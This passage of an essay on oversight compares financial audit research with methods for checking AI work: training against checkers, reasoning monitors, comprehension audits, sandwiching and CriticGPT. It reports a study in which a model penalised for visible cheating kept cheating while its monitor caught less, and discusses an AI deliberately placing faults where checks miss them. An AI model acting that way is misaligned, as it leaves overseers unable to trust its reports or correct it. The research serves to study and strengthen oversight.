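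More recent results are harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the serious deficiency rate at the Big Four fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% over two years. Had the earlier trend continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been 14% to 17%. The article estimates the odds of a fall this large occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000.

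Better audits could explain the fall in reported faults, but the US government had also replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The article suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though it acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. An overseer can't tell from a fall in reported faults alone whether the work has improved or the checking has weakened, even when the work to be checked is selected at random.

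### Looking in the right place and finding nothing

Random selection also depends on the examiner recognising a fault. In the two-account game, suppose the auditor recognises only 40% of the misstatements in the account they check. The auditor's best strategy is then to check the risky account about 64% of the time, but misstating either account still earns the manager about 2.3. No split makes honesty the better choice for both accounts.

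To deter fraud, the auditor has to catch at least 33% of misstatements in the risky account and 23% in the quiet one. With one check to divide between the accounts, the auditor must therefore recognise at least 56% (33% + 23%) of the misstatements they examine. Below that rate, no way of choosing which account to check will deter fraud in both, so the auditor needs more checks, better skills or a larger penalty.

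Tax authorities have had this problem with random audits. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared random audits by the US tax authority with data from investigations aimed at particular kinds of evasion. The random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. After correcting for this, they estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20% in the top 1%. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% came from sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect.

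Choosing taxpayers at random meant the rich couldn't avoid selection by looking ordinary, but it didn't help the examiner find money held through a chain of foreign companies. Guyton and colleagues also argue that high audit rates at the top encourage wealthy people to pay for better concealment. Sealy and Simon found something similar among managers who still chose fraud. The correction relies on a model, because nobody has a complete list of hidden accounts.

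Corporate fraud poses the same difficulty, since nobody can count the frauds that remain secret. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) got around this by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002. After the collapse, new auditors, regulators and the press scrutinized those clients much more closely. If the clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with, any extra frauds found among them mean that similar frauds must have stayed hidden elsewhere.

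On this reasoning, only about one in three corporate frauds comes to light in normal times, and roughly 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The estimate of hidden fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. It could also be too low, because it assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. The method is also useful to an overseer, because a sudden, thorough check of one group can reveal how much the usual checks miss, even if nobody knows in advance where the faults are.

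External auditors rarely find the frauds that come to light. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 global report, 43% of cases were detected through tips and only 3% through external audits. More than half of the tips came from employees. These figures make auditors look worse than they are, because most of the cases involved theft by staff, often in amounts too small to be material to a company's accounts. The report also covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

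Still, a tip helps an investigator as the hints helped in the software tests, by narrowing the search to a particular transaction, supplier or manager. Companies get tips because people often can't commit fraud without others seeing something odd, and some of those others speak up. An AI system working alone has no colleagues who might notice. Other AI systems could watch for problems, but only if they see the relevant work and their reports reach a person.

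### Honest mistakes and training against a checker

This applies to AI to the extent that the location of faults depends on where people check. Unintentional mistakes, such as the old flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, stay where they are whichever files a scanner reads first, so a good risk ranking remains good. An AI system that deliberately chose where to put a fault would be in much the same position as Bowlin's managers.

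Training can also leave a model with faults that checks tend to miss, even without any intention to deceive. Developers often train a model by rewarding work that a checker accepts and penalising work that it rejects. Suppose a batch of the model's work contains 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and the checker catches 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45 in total. If training eliminates the faults the checker caught and leaves the others, the next batch will contain 10 obvious faults and 45 subtle ones. The same checker would catch only 12 or 13 of those 55.

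The checker's recall has fallen from 45% to 23%, although nobody has changed it. Reported faults have fallen by 72% but real faults by only 45%, so the work has improved much less than the reports suggest. An overseer who kept using the old recall figure would estimate that about 28 faults remained, half the true number. Real training is less tidy than this example, and could also teach a model to avoid subtle faults or add new faults that the checker accepts.

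Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the more worrying outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while another model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised these signs heavily during training, the model continued to cheat, but the monitor detected much less of it. The same kind of monitor had worked well when its verdicts weren't used in training. They recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning, even though this means giving up some immediate improvement in behaviour.

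An overseer could apply the same idea to reviews of finished work by giving a random sample to a separate checker and keeping its verdicts out of training. The random sample would include work that a risk ranking misses, and the separation would keep training from lowering the checker's recall. The separate checker would have to catch at least some of the faults that the training checker misses, or its clean results would mean very little. The separation is also hard to maintain. If developers discard every model that fails the separate check and keep trying until one passes, they are selecting for faults that the check misses, though more slowly than if they trained on its verdicts.

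## What expert auditors notice without being told

In experiments, trained auditors often overlook evidence of fraud in the documents in front of them until someone tells them what kind of evidence to consider. So experienced people may not catch faults that other checks miss, even though they have seen what trouble looks like.

*Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014) describes two of these experiments. In the first, auditors estimated a client's sales for the year, as they would to check the figure a client reports. The researchers had planted an inconsistency between the client's sales and its nonfinancial measures, such as employee numbers or production space. The auditors generally missed it. Only a minority used the nonfinancial measures, and they relied on them no more heavily when the measures pointed to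 fraud.

Suppose a company had sales of $100 million last year and reports $120 million this year, although its workforce and factory space both shrank by 5%. An auditor who assumes that sales will keep growing at last year's rate of 15% expects $115 million, so the reported figure looks plausible. One who assumes that sales change in proportion to workforce and factory space expects $95 million, and has to explain the $25 million difference.

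In the second experiment, Brazel and colleagues prompted some auditors to consider what the nonfinancial measures implied, and varied whether the risk of fraud was high or low. Prompted auditors were more likely to lower their estimate of the client's sales because its operations were shrinking, especially when the risk of fraud was high. Without the prompt, high risk made little difference. A general warning apparently doesn't help much if the auditor doesn't know which evidence to examine. Like AI reviewers, people can miss a problem in an open search that they would catch if told what to check.

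The prompt named the evidence that the researchers had altered, just as Park and colleagues' definitions named the faults they had inserted. But an auditor has good reason to choose this prompt without suspecting a particular client. Brazel (2018), in *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies*, notes that companies committing fraud tend to show large gaps between growth in revenue and growth in things like stores and employees. In *Pay attention to nonfinancial measures when performing audits* (Meyer, 2015), Brazel suggests investigating when revenue growth is ahead by 20% or more, and the gap in the example is 25 percentage points.

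NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* describes a more systematic test, using 429 confirmed US frauds and the records of companies that hadn't committed fraud. The two comparisons auditors used most relied only on the company's own accounts, and both were poor signs of fraud. The best sign was revenue growing much faster than the rest of the industry's. Auditors can therefore get a useful hint from past frauds, even when they have no prior reason to suspect the client. Overseers of AI have no comparable collection of confirmed sabotage, so they would have to guess which comparisons to make.

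Auditors can also see a warning and fail to act on it. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which 173 auditors saw a possible sign of fraud in the results of a data test. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised the matter with their boss or the client's managers, compared with 26% of those told they had inherited it.

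Adding a memo on how the test was developed raised the 26% to 34%. If the three groups were about equal in size, that increase could easily be chance, though the researchers consider it substantial. The gap between 54% and 26% is much harder to explain by chance. The researchers attribute it to a weaker sense of ownership, which could also affect an overseer who receives alerts from a monitor that another team built.

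### Knowing what an error looks like

Bonner (1990), Bedard and Biggs (1991) and Hammersley (2006) studied what experienced auditors know that others don't. Much of this is knowledge of which errors produce which patterns in the accounts. An unusually high profit margin, for example, could have several causes. If the company invented a sale, the amount customers owe will also be too high. If it received goods but never recorded the supplier's bill, the amount it owes suppliers will be too low. If it counted some stock twice, the stock figure will be too high, but the amounts owed by customers and to suppliers will be correct.

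Someone who knows these patterns can recognise one from only part of it. An auditor who sees a high margin and unusually low debts to suppliers may look for an unrecorded bill before seeing any other evidence of it. Hammersley found that auditors who specialise in an industry could fill in a partial pattern when the client was from that industry. In effect, they give themselves a hint about where to look, so they can check for a particular error instead of searching for any error. This depends on having seen the pattern, or something like it, before, so it is less likely to work for a new kind of fault.

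Experience also seems to make auditors better at telling sound accounts from unsound ones, not just more suspicious. In *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments*, Enget (2015) cites an experiment by Knapp and Knapp in which audit managers rated the risk of fraud higher than less senior auditors did when fraud was present, and lower when it was absent. A strict prompt helped the AI models that Ho and colleagues tested much less, because it made them reject sound proposals along with unsound ones.

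Knowing about a risk also changes what auditors ask. *Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality*, a preliminary paper by Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), had 71 auditors interview a client's financial controller, played by actors with accounting experience, over Zoom about whether the client's top-selling product had become obsolete. Auditors who knew that a competitor had just launched a product that might be technologically superior asked more specific questions than those who didn't, and more of their questions assumed that a problem existed.

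The wording of a question matters because a client may want to hide a problem. Buchanan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to sell an iPod with a known fault. Sellers were more likely to admit the fault when asked "What problems does it have?" than when asked "What can you tell me about it?" A seller can answer the general question truthfully without mentioning the fault, but has to lie to hide it from a buyer who asks about problems.

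A third group of auditors didn't know about the competitor, but first wrote down facts the controller might know that would suggest the product was obsolete. Their questions became more specific, and the researchers found no difference in quality between their questions and those of auditors who knew about the competitor. With only 71 people in three groups, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The auditors also planned more questions that assumed a problem, but didn't ask more of them in the interview, perhaps because such questions feel confrontational.

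This exercise is promising for oversight because it draws on what the overseer already knows and doesn't require a tip. But somebody had told these auditors which product to ask about and what might be wrong with it. An overseer should also be careful about asking an AI reviewer such questions. Unlike a client who wants to look good and so has no reason to invent problems, a model asked a question that assumes a fault may report one that doesn't exist.

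### Hints and checklists that backfire

More information about risk can lead auditors to do more work without doing more useful work. Goizueta Business School summarises a study by Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous, who asked 54 audit seniors, the people who plan and supervise much of an audit, to design tests of a client's revenue. The case contained clues to a fraud modelled on a real one. The company was pushing a few distributors to take more goods than they needed, and recording sales of goods it hadn't yet delivered.

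Some of the seniors also learned of a serious weakness, unrelated to the fraud, in how the client recorded revenue. They rated the risk of fraud higher and made more changes to the audit plan, but their plans were worse. Most of the changes only made samples larger, and few seniors aimed their tests at a specific risk.

A larger sample is more likely to include invoices from the scheme. But if the auditor only checks that each invoice has a matching order, and the distributors really did place the orders, those invoices will look sound however many the auditor examines. Auditors call this non-sampling risk. A better test would be to pick the distributors with unusually large orders just before year-end and find out whether they can return the goods.

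The seniors worked alone, whereas in a real audit they could have consulted managers and partners. Those who knew of the weakness were more likely to see a need to consult a risk specialist, so a full team might have corrected the plans. Still, the extra information made the seniors' plans worse, even though it was accurate and concerned the right part of the accounts. An overseer who hears that an AI system is weak in one area could respond the same way, by ordering more of the usual tests.

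Checklists of warning signs can cause a different problem. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood asked 140 audit seniors from four of the largest firms to judge the risk of fraud at a fictional textbook publisher. Some saw only relevant facts, while others also saw irrelevant ones, and half of the seniors used a checklist. An irrelevant fact, such as which days the company gives as paid holidays, is equally likely at an honest company and a fraudulent one, so it shouldn't affect the estimated risk. But earlier studies had found that such facts lower auditors' estimates, an error known as dilution.

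One explanation is that people judge how closely a company resembles their picture of a fraudulent one. If three of four facts match the picture, the resemblance looks strong. With four irrelevant facts added, only three of eight match, so the resemblance looks weaker. Wood expected a checklist to make this worse because it gives the auditor a picture to match. As predicted, irrelevant facts lowered the estimates of seniors with a checklist more than those of seniors without one, even when the risk of fraud was high.

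Wood also describes a 1989 experiment by Pincus in which a questionnaire about signs of fraud made no significant difference when the case was honest. When the case was fraudulent, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who didn't. Asare and Wright found much the same with a standard risk checklist in 2004, and auditors in their experiment who started from a standard audit plan also designed less effective tests for the fraud. A ready-made list may lead people to stop thinking once they reach the end of it.

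Lists can still help overseers. Brazel and colleagues' prompt worked, as did the lists that auditors wrote for themselves in Buchanan and colleagues' study. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* also reports a benefit from prompting auditors to link warning signs to what managers want to achieve. These prompts made people think about a particular kind of evidence or motive, whereas the checklists that did harm fed into an overall rating of risk. That difference could explain the conflicting results, though no experiment here compared the two uses directly. This explanation would also fit the finding that GPT-5.4 could describe a flaw in a research proposal and still rate it as sound.

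Higher rank also offers some protection. Wood cites a study by Shelton in which irrelevant facts diluted the judgements of seniors but not those of partners and experienced managers. Firms often have seniors, the group most prone to dilution, make the first assessment of fraud risk, although managers and partners then review it.

An ordinary auditor mainly asks whether reliable documents support a transaction, while a fraud specialist asks whether the transaction took place, since a fraudster can produce perfect paperwork. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010) reports an experiment with 85 accounting students in which those led to think like fraud specialists assessed the risk of fraud better than those who thought like auditors. Chui also cites studies in which real specialists were more sensitive than auditors to signs of fraud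 when the risk was high.

Enget's results are more mixed. In a sample of 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals, those with a fraud qualification assessed the risk more accurately, but they didn't write better audit plans and tended to order too much work. Experience with fraud cases did improve the plans. The sample is small for the number of traits Enget compared, but the result is plausible, because assessing a risk and designing a test to expose it are separate skills, and a course may teach the first more easily.

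### Learning to spot errors when AI writes the code

Overseers may need experience of faults, which programmers have traditionally gained by writing broken code and working out why it fails. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn this when AI writes the code. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

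The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors unaided.

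How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
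| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who relied on AI to find their errors learned the least, which is worrying for oversight. But these groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who were struggling may have asked for more help. The main comparison is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random. It still covers only about an hour of learning, in people who didn't need Trio for their jobs. The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, a much older model. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do the whole task to leave people with even less understanding.

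Trials of AI's effect on learning have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Access to AI raised their scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and the gain lasted at least a week. In Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers, access to AI lowered scores by 0.74 standard deviations.

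*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares these and other trials. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among students who had AI explain ideas, while students who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's work at the time but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI can evidently teach people well, but someone in a hurry has little reason to use it that way.

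These trials measure how well people learn something new. They don't test whether experts lose a skill they already have, and the evidence on that from AI companies is so far mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

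### Testing whether people understand their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring the problem with comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The auditors work inside the company for an extended period and choose which contributions to examine, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for it, however much of it AI did.

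The auditors can choose a contribution because it is important or unusual, or because the records suggest that people barely looked at it. They should also choose some at random. If the responsible staff couldn't explain a quarter of all contributions, nine random audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those contributions. If they couldn't explain 5%, 45 audits would be needed for the same chance. A few random audits can therefore reveal that poor understanding is common, but would probably miss a rare case.

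The auditors prepare in secret, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. Somebody in the group has to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, but only good familiarity with the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

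The proposal gives an invented example of how this might work. A team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could rank above a completed one. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

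The auditor in this example didn't need to know about the fault. An experienced engineer would think to ask how the system handles incomplete data, which is a good question about almost any software that ranks results. The auditor can also catch the problem without reading every line, because the leader's wrong answer shows where to look. But a less experienced auditor might have accepted the first explanation.

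One critical gap in understanding is enough for a failure. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

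A team can pass even when its work is wrong. In a second invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, gets a normal one and reports that. When questioned, the engineer admits there was no justification for discarding the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate understanding from good judgement, partly so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes. An overseer would still need other checks to find the mistakes. The auditors in Brazel and colleagues' experiments presumably understood how sales figures work, but most missed the inconsistency.

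### Is human review really declining?

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for changes without them, both measured against the same early-2024 rate.

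These figures suggest that reviewers are spreading a similar effort over far more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line attracts 46% as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of contributors. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use were still reviewed by a second person. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automated tools, the share reviewed by a second person fell from about 50% to below 30%.

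Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say. The line counts also include automatically generated files. The study covers public projects, while the proposal is aimed at private research inside the leading companies. The study supports the claim that human attention per line has fallen, but it provides little evidence about whether people still understand the important parts.

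### Objections to comprehension audits

Staff might cram before the meeting or recite AI-written answers. The short notice and follow-up questions should make this difficult, and auditors can fail a team whose answers seem rehearsed. Bodkin and colleagues also want the process to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. That may be hard when a failure delays a release the rest of the company is waiting for.

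Auditors who depend on the company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. The proposed remedies are a review board, rotation of auditors and, ideally, a law that requires the audits and stops companies from choosing their auditors. A law would also make it harder for companies to weaken the audits to keep up with competitors.

A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if AI can review it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate on its own, so companies should keep requiring human understanding until someone does. The low recall of AI reviewers in several of the earlier tests partly supports this view, although newer models are improving quickly. Human reviewers also miss a lot, so the case for keeping them is strongest where they would catch faults that the AI misses.

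Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and use about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. If every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understand their work or the audit was too easy.

One test would be to include some teams whose members had deliberately not read part of their own code, and see whether the auditors noticed. The auditors would need to know about as much as the people they question, and to have enough experience with broken systems to ask about cases like the unfinished run. If AI takes over most debugging, fewer people will get that experience.

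## People judging answers with a model's help

An overseer who doesn't know enough to question a piece of work can ask an AI model to explain it, but then has to judge whether the explanation is true. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can do this. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then judge the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good and discredited research. They are in much the same position as someone overseeing a very capable AI, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

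Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. They used questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other had up to five minutes to answer each question about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
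|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did much better than either the model or people alone. But the test was small, with four people per task answering 100 questions with help and 100 without. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who had scored too well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), because sandwiching needs people who lack something the model can supply. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Seeing the answers probably made little difference, since accuracy rose by less than one point between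 the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The model's help raised confidence more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the four people's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

### Who knew the answer?

For the story questions, participants could ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then find it in the text, so the model's response determined which passage they checked. The exam questions had no text to check, so participants had to rely on their own knowledge or on signs of uncertainty in the model's answers. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model would contradict itself.

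Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found little sign in the transcripts that longer questioning helped. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The story questions showed no such pattern. The version published in 2026, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues), adds that people did best on the exam questions when they didn't consult the model.

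People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the others. They would score 57% alone, as the participants did. If they accept the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score 76%, close to the participants' 75%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, a little below the participants' 77%, so checking quotations may have helped there.

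Under this strategy, the benefit of adding a person is:

*gain over the model alone = share of answers the person knows × model's error rate*

For the exam questions, the gain is 43% × 43%, or about 18 percentage points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the gain would be only 2 points, even though the person knew as much as before. The person also wouldn't catch any errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant to help with.

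The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because they take longer to discuss and people get more of them wrong whatever they do. The model may also have been right less than 57% of the time on the questions people found hard. If so, their questioning must have made up some of the difference.

### When the model is right three times out of four

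Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when they asked it directly, got exactly three of the four right. They told participants that the model was usually right and taught them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Participants then chatted with the model, spending a median of about seven minutes on each question.

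Accuracy was 55% before the conversations and 71% afterwards. People would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

According to the published counts, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but failed to reach the right answer on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. This accounts for the shortfall. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't need to catch an error. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that gives consistent wrong answers.

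Half of the participants also read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers, a one-round version of a debate between two models. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Those who read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their stated probabilities were less accurate overall because they trusted the model less and it was usually right. Offering a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

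Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, because someone who accepts every answer scores 75% but catches no errors. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay, an overseer might prefer people who catch 72 errors, even if they also doubt 100 right answers. But as the model improves, people doubt more right answers for each error they catch. If the model were right 99% of the time, and the same people still caught the same share of its errors and doubted the same share of its right answers, they would doubt nearly 50 right answers for each error they caught.

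### Twenty minutes of research

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them check the answers online. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers made a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched for about 20 minutes without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

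Some of these suggestions were good directed checks. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 first suggested looking up the meaning of that word in one of the options, which is probably what an expert would have recommended. But experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and they thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

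The freelancers with suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so after hours of research both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which people earned $15 for each right answer and could stop early.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer held good researchers back, but it suggests that a capable person could answer many of these questions from the web.

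Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A rational person would still become slightly more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none, whether or not the answer was right. Suppose an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, and a search would expose the error one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 21%. People become overconfident when they treat a weak search as a strong one. People new to a subject are especially likely to do this, because they can't easily tell how good their search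 was.

These results don't rule out better methods, because the participants weren't experts, the questions had only two options and the models are old. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who only read a leading model's answer and reasoning. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Teams tended to do best when the people were better at the task than the AI, but overseers will increasingly be worse at it.

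### Asking the model for flaws

A model can also help by pointing out specific faults for a person to confirm, so the person doesn't have to judge the whole answer at once. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 on summaries of an aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

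People who saw the model's criticisms listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers, and people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The longer lists were nearly as accurate. The writers judged 71% of the flaws people listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% without.

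People still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since the texts were short enough for people to check a criticism against the original within minutes. That is probably why this method succeeded, while people failed on the legal and medical questions. Anyone can check whether a summary omits that a story takes place in a video game, without the expertise needed to check a claim about evidence law.

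The model also didn't mention every flaw it could detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having the model write two answers and comparing two methods of choosing between them. In the first, the model chose the answer it considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each answer, people judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the answer with the less serious one won. If the first method picks better answers, the model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state.

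The first method did pick better summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. It was also better for a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition and for questions about a passage. So a model doesn't always recognise more than it can state. Part of the gap for summaries may also exist because the model learned to recognise, for example, the style of writers whose summaries tended to be poor, rather than particular flaws.

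An overseer who sees only the written criticisms misses this extra information, so it might help to also show the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be flawed. If the model rates a flaw as likely but gives no convincing criticism, the overseer would have reason to keep looking, but wouldn't know where.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the same idea to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a review had caught it. The contractors also tried each bug on an AI reviewer and aimed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

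CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They acknowledge that some people could surely have done better than the models.

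Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT invented bugs or raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. The researchers could control this trade-off by having the software generate several reviews and choose among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. They didn't know which setting would be best for training a model.

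People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms. Consistent with this, they kept or deleted comments more often than they added new ones.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless, then asked a second person to review the answers it had criticised. The second person agreed that 24% of these had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers checked flawless-rated answers without any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The comparison exaggerates how much the criticisms helped people see problems, because CriticGPT had also selected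 the criticised answers as likely to have them, though that selection is itself useful to an overseer.

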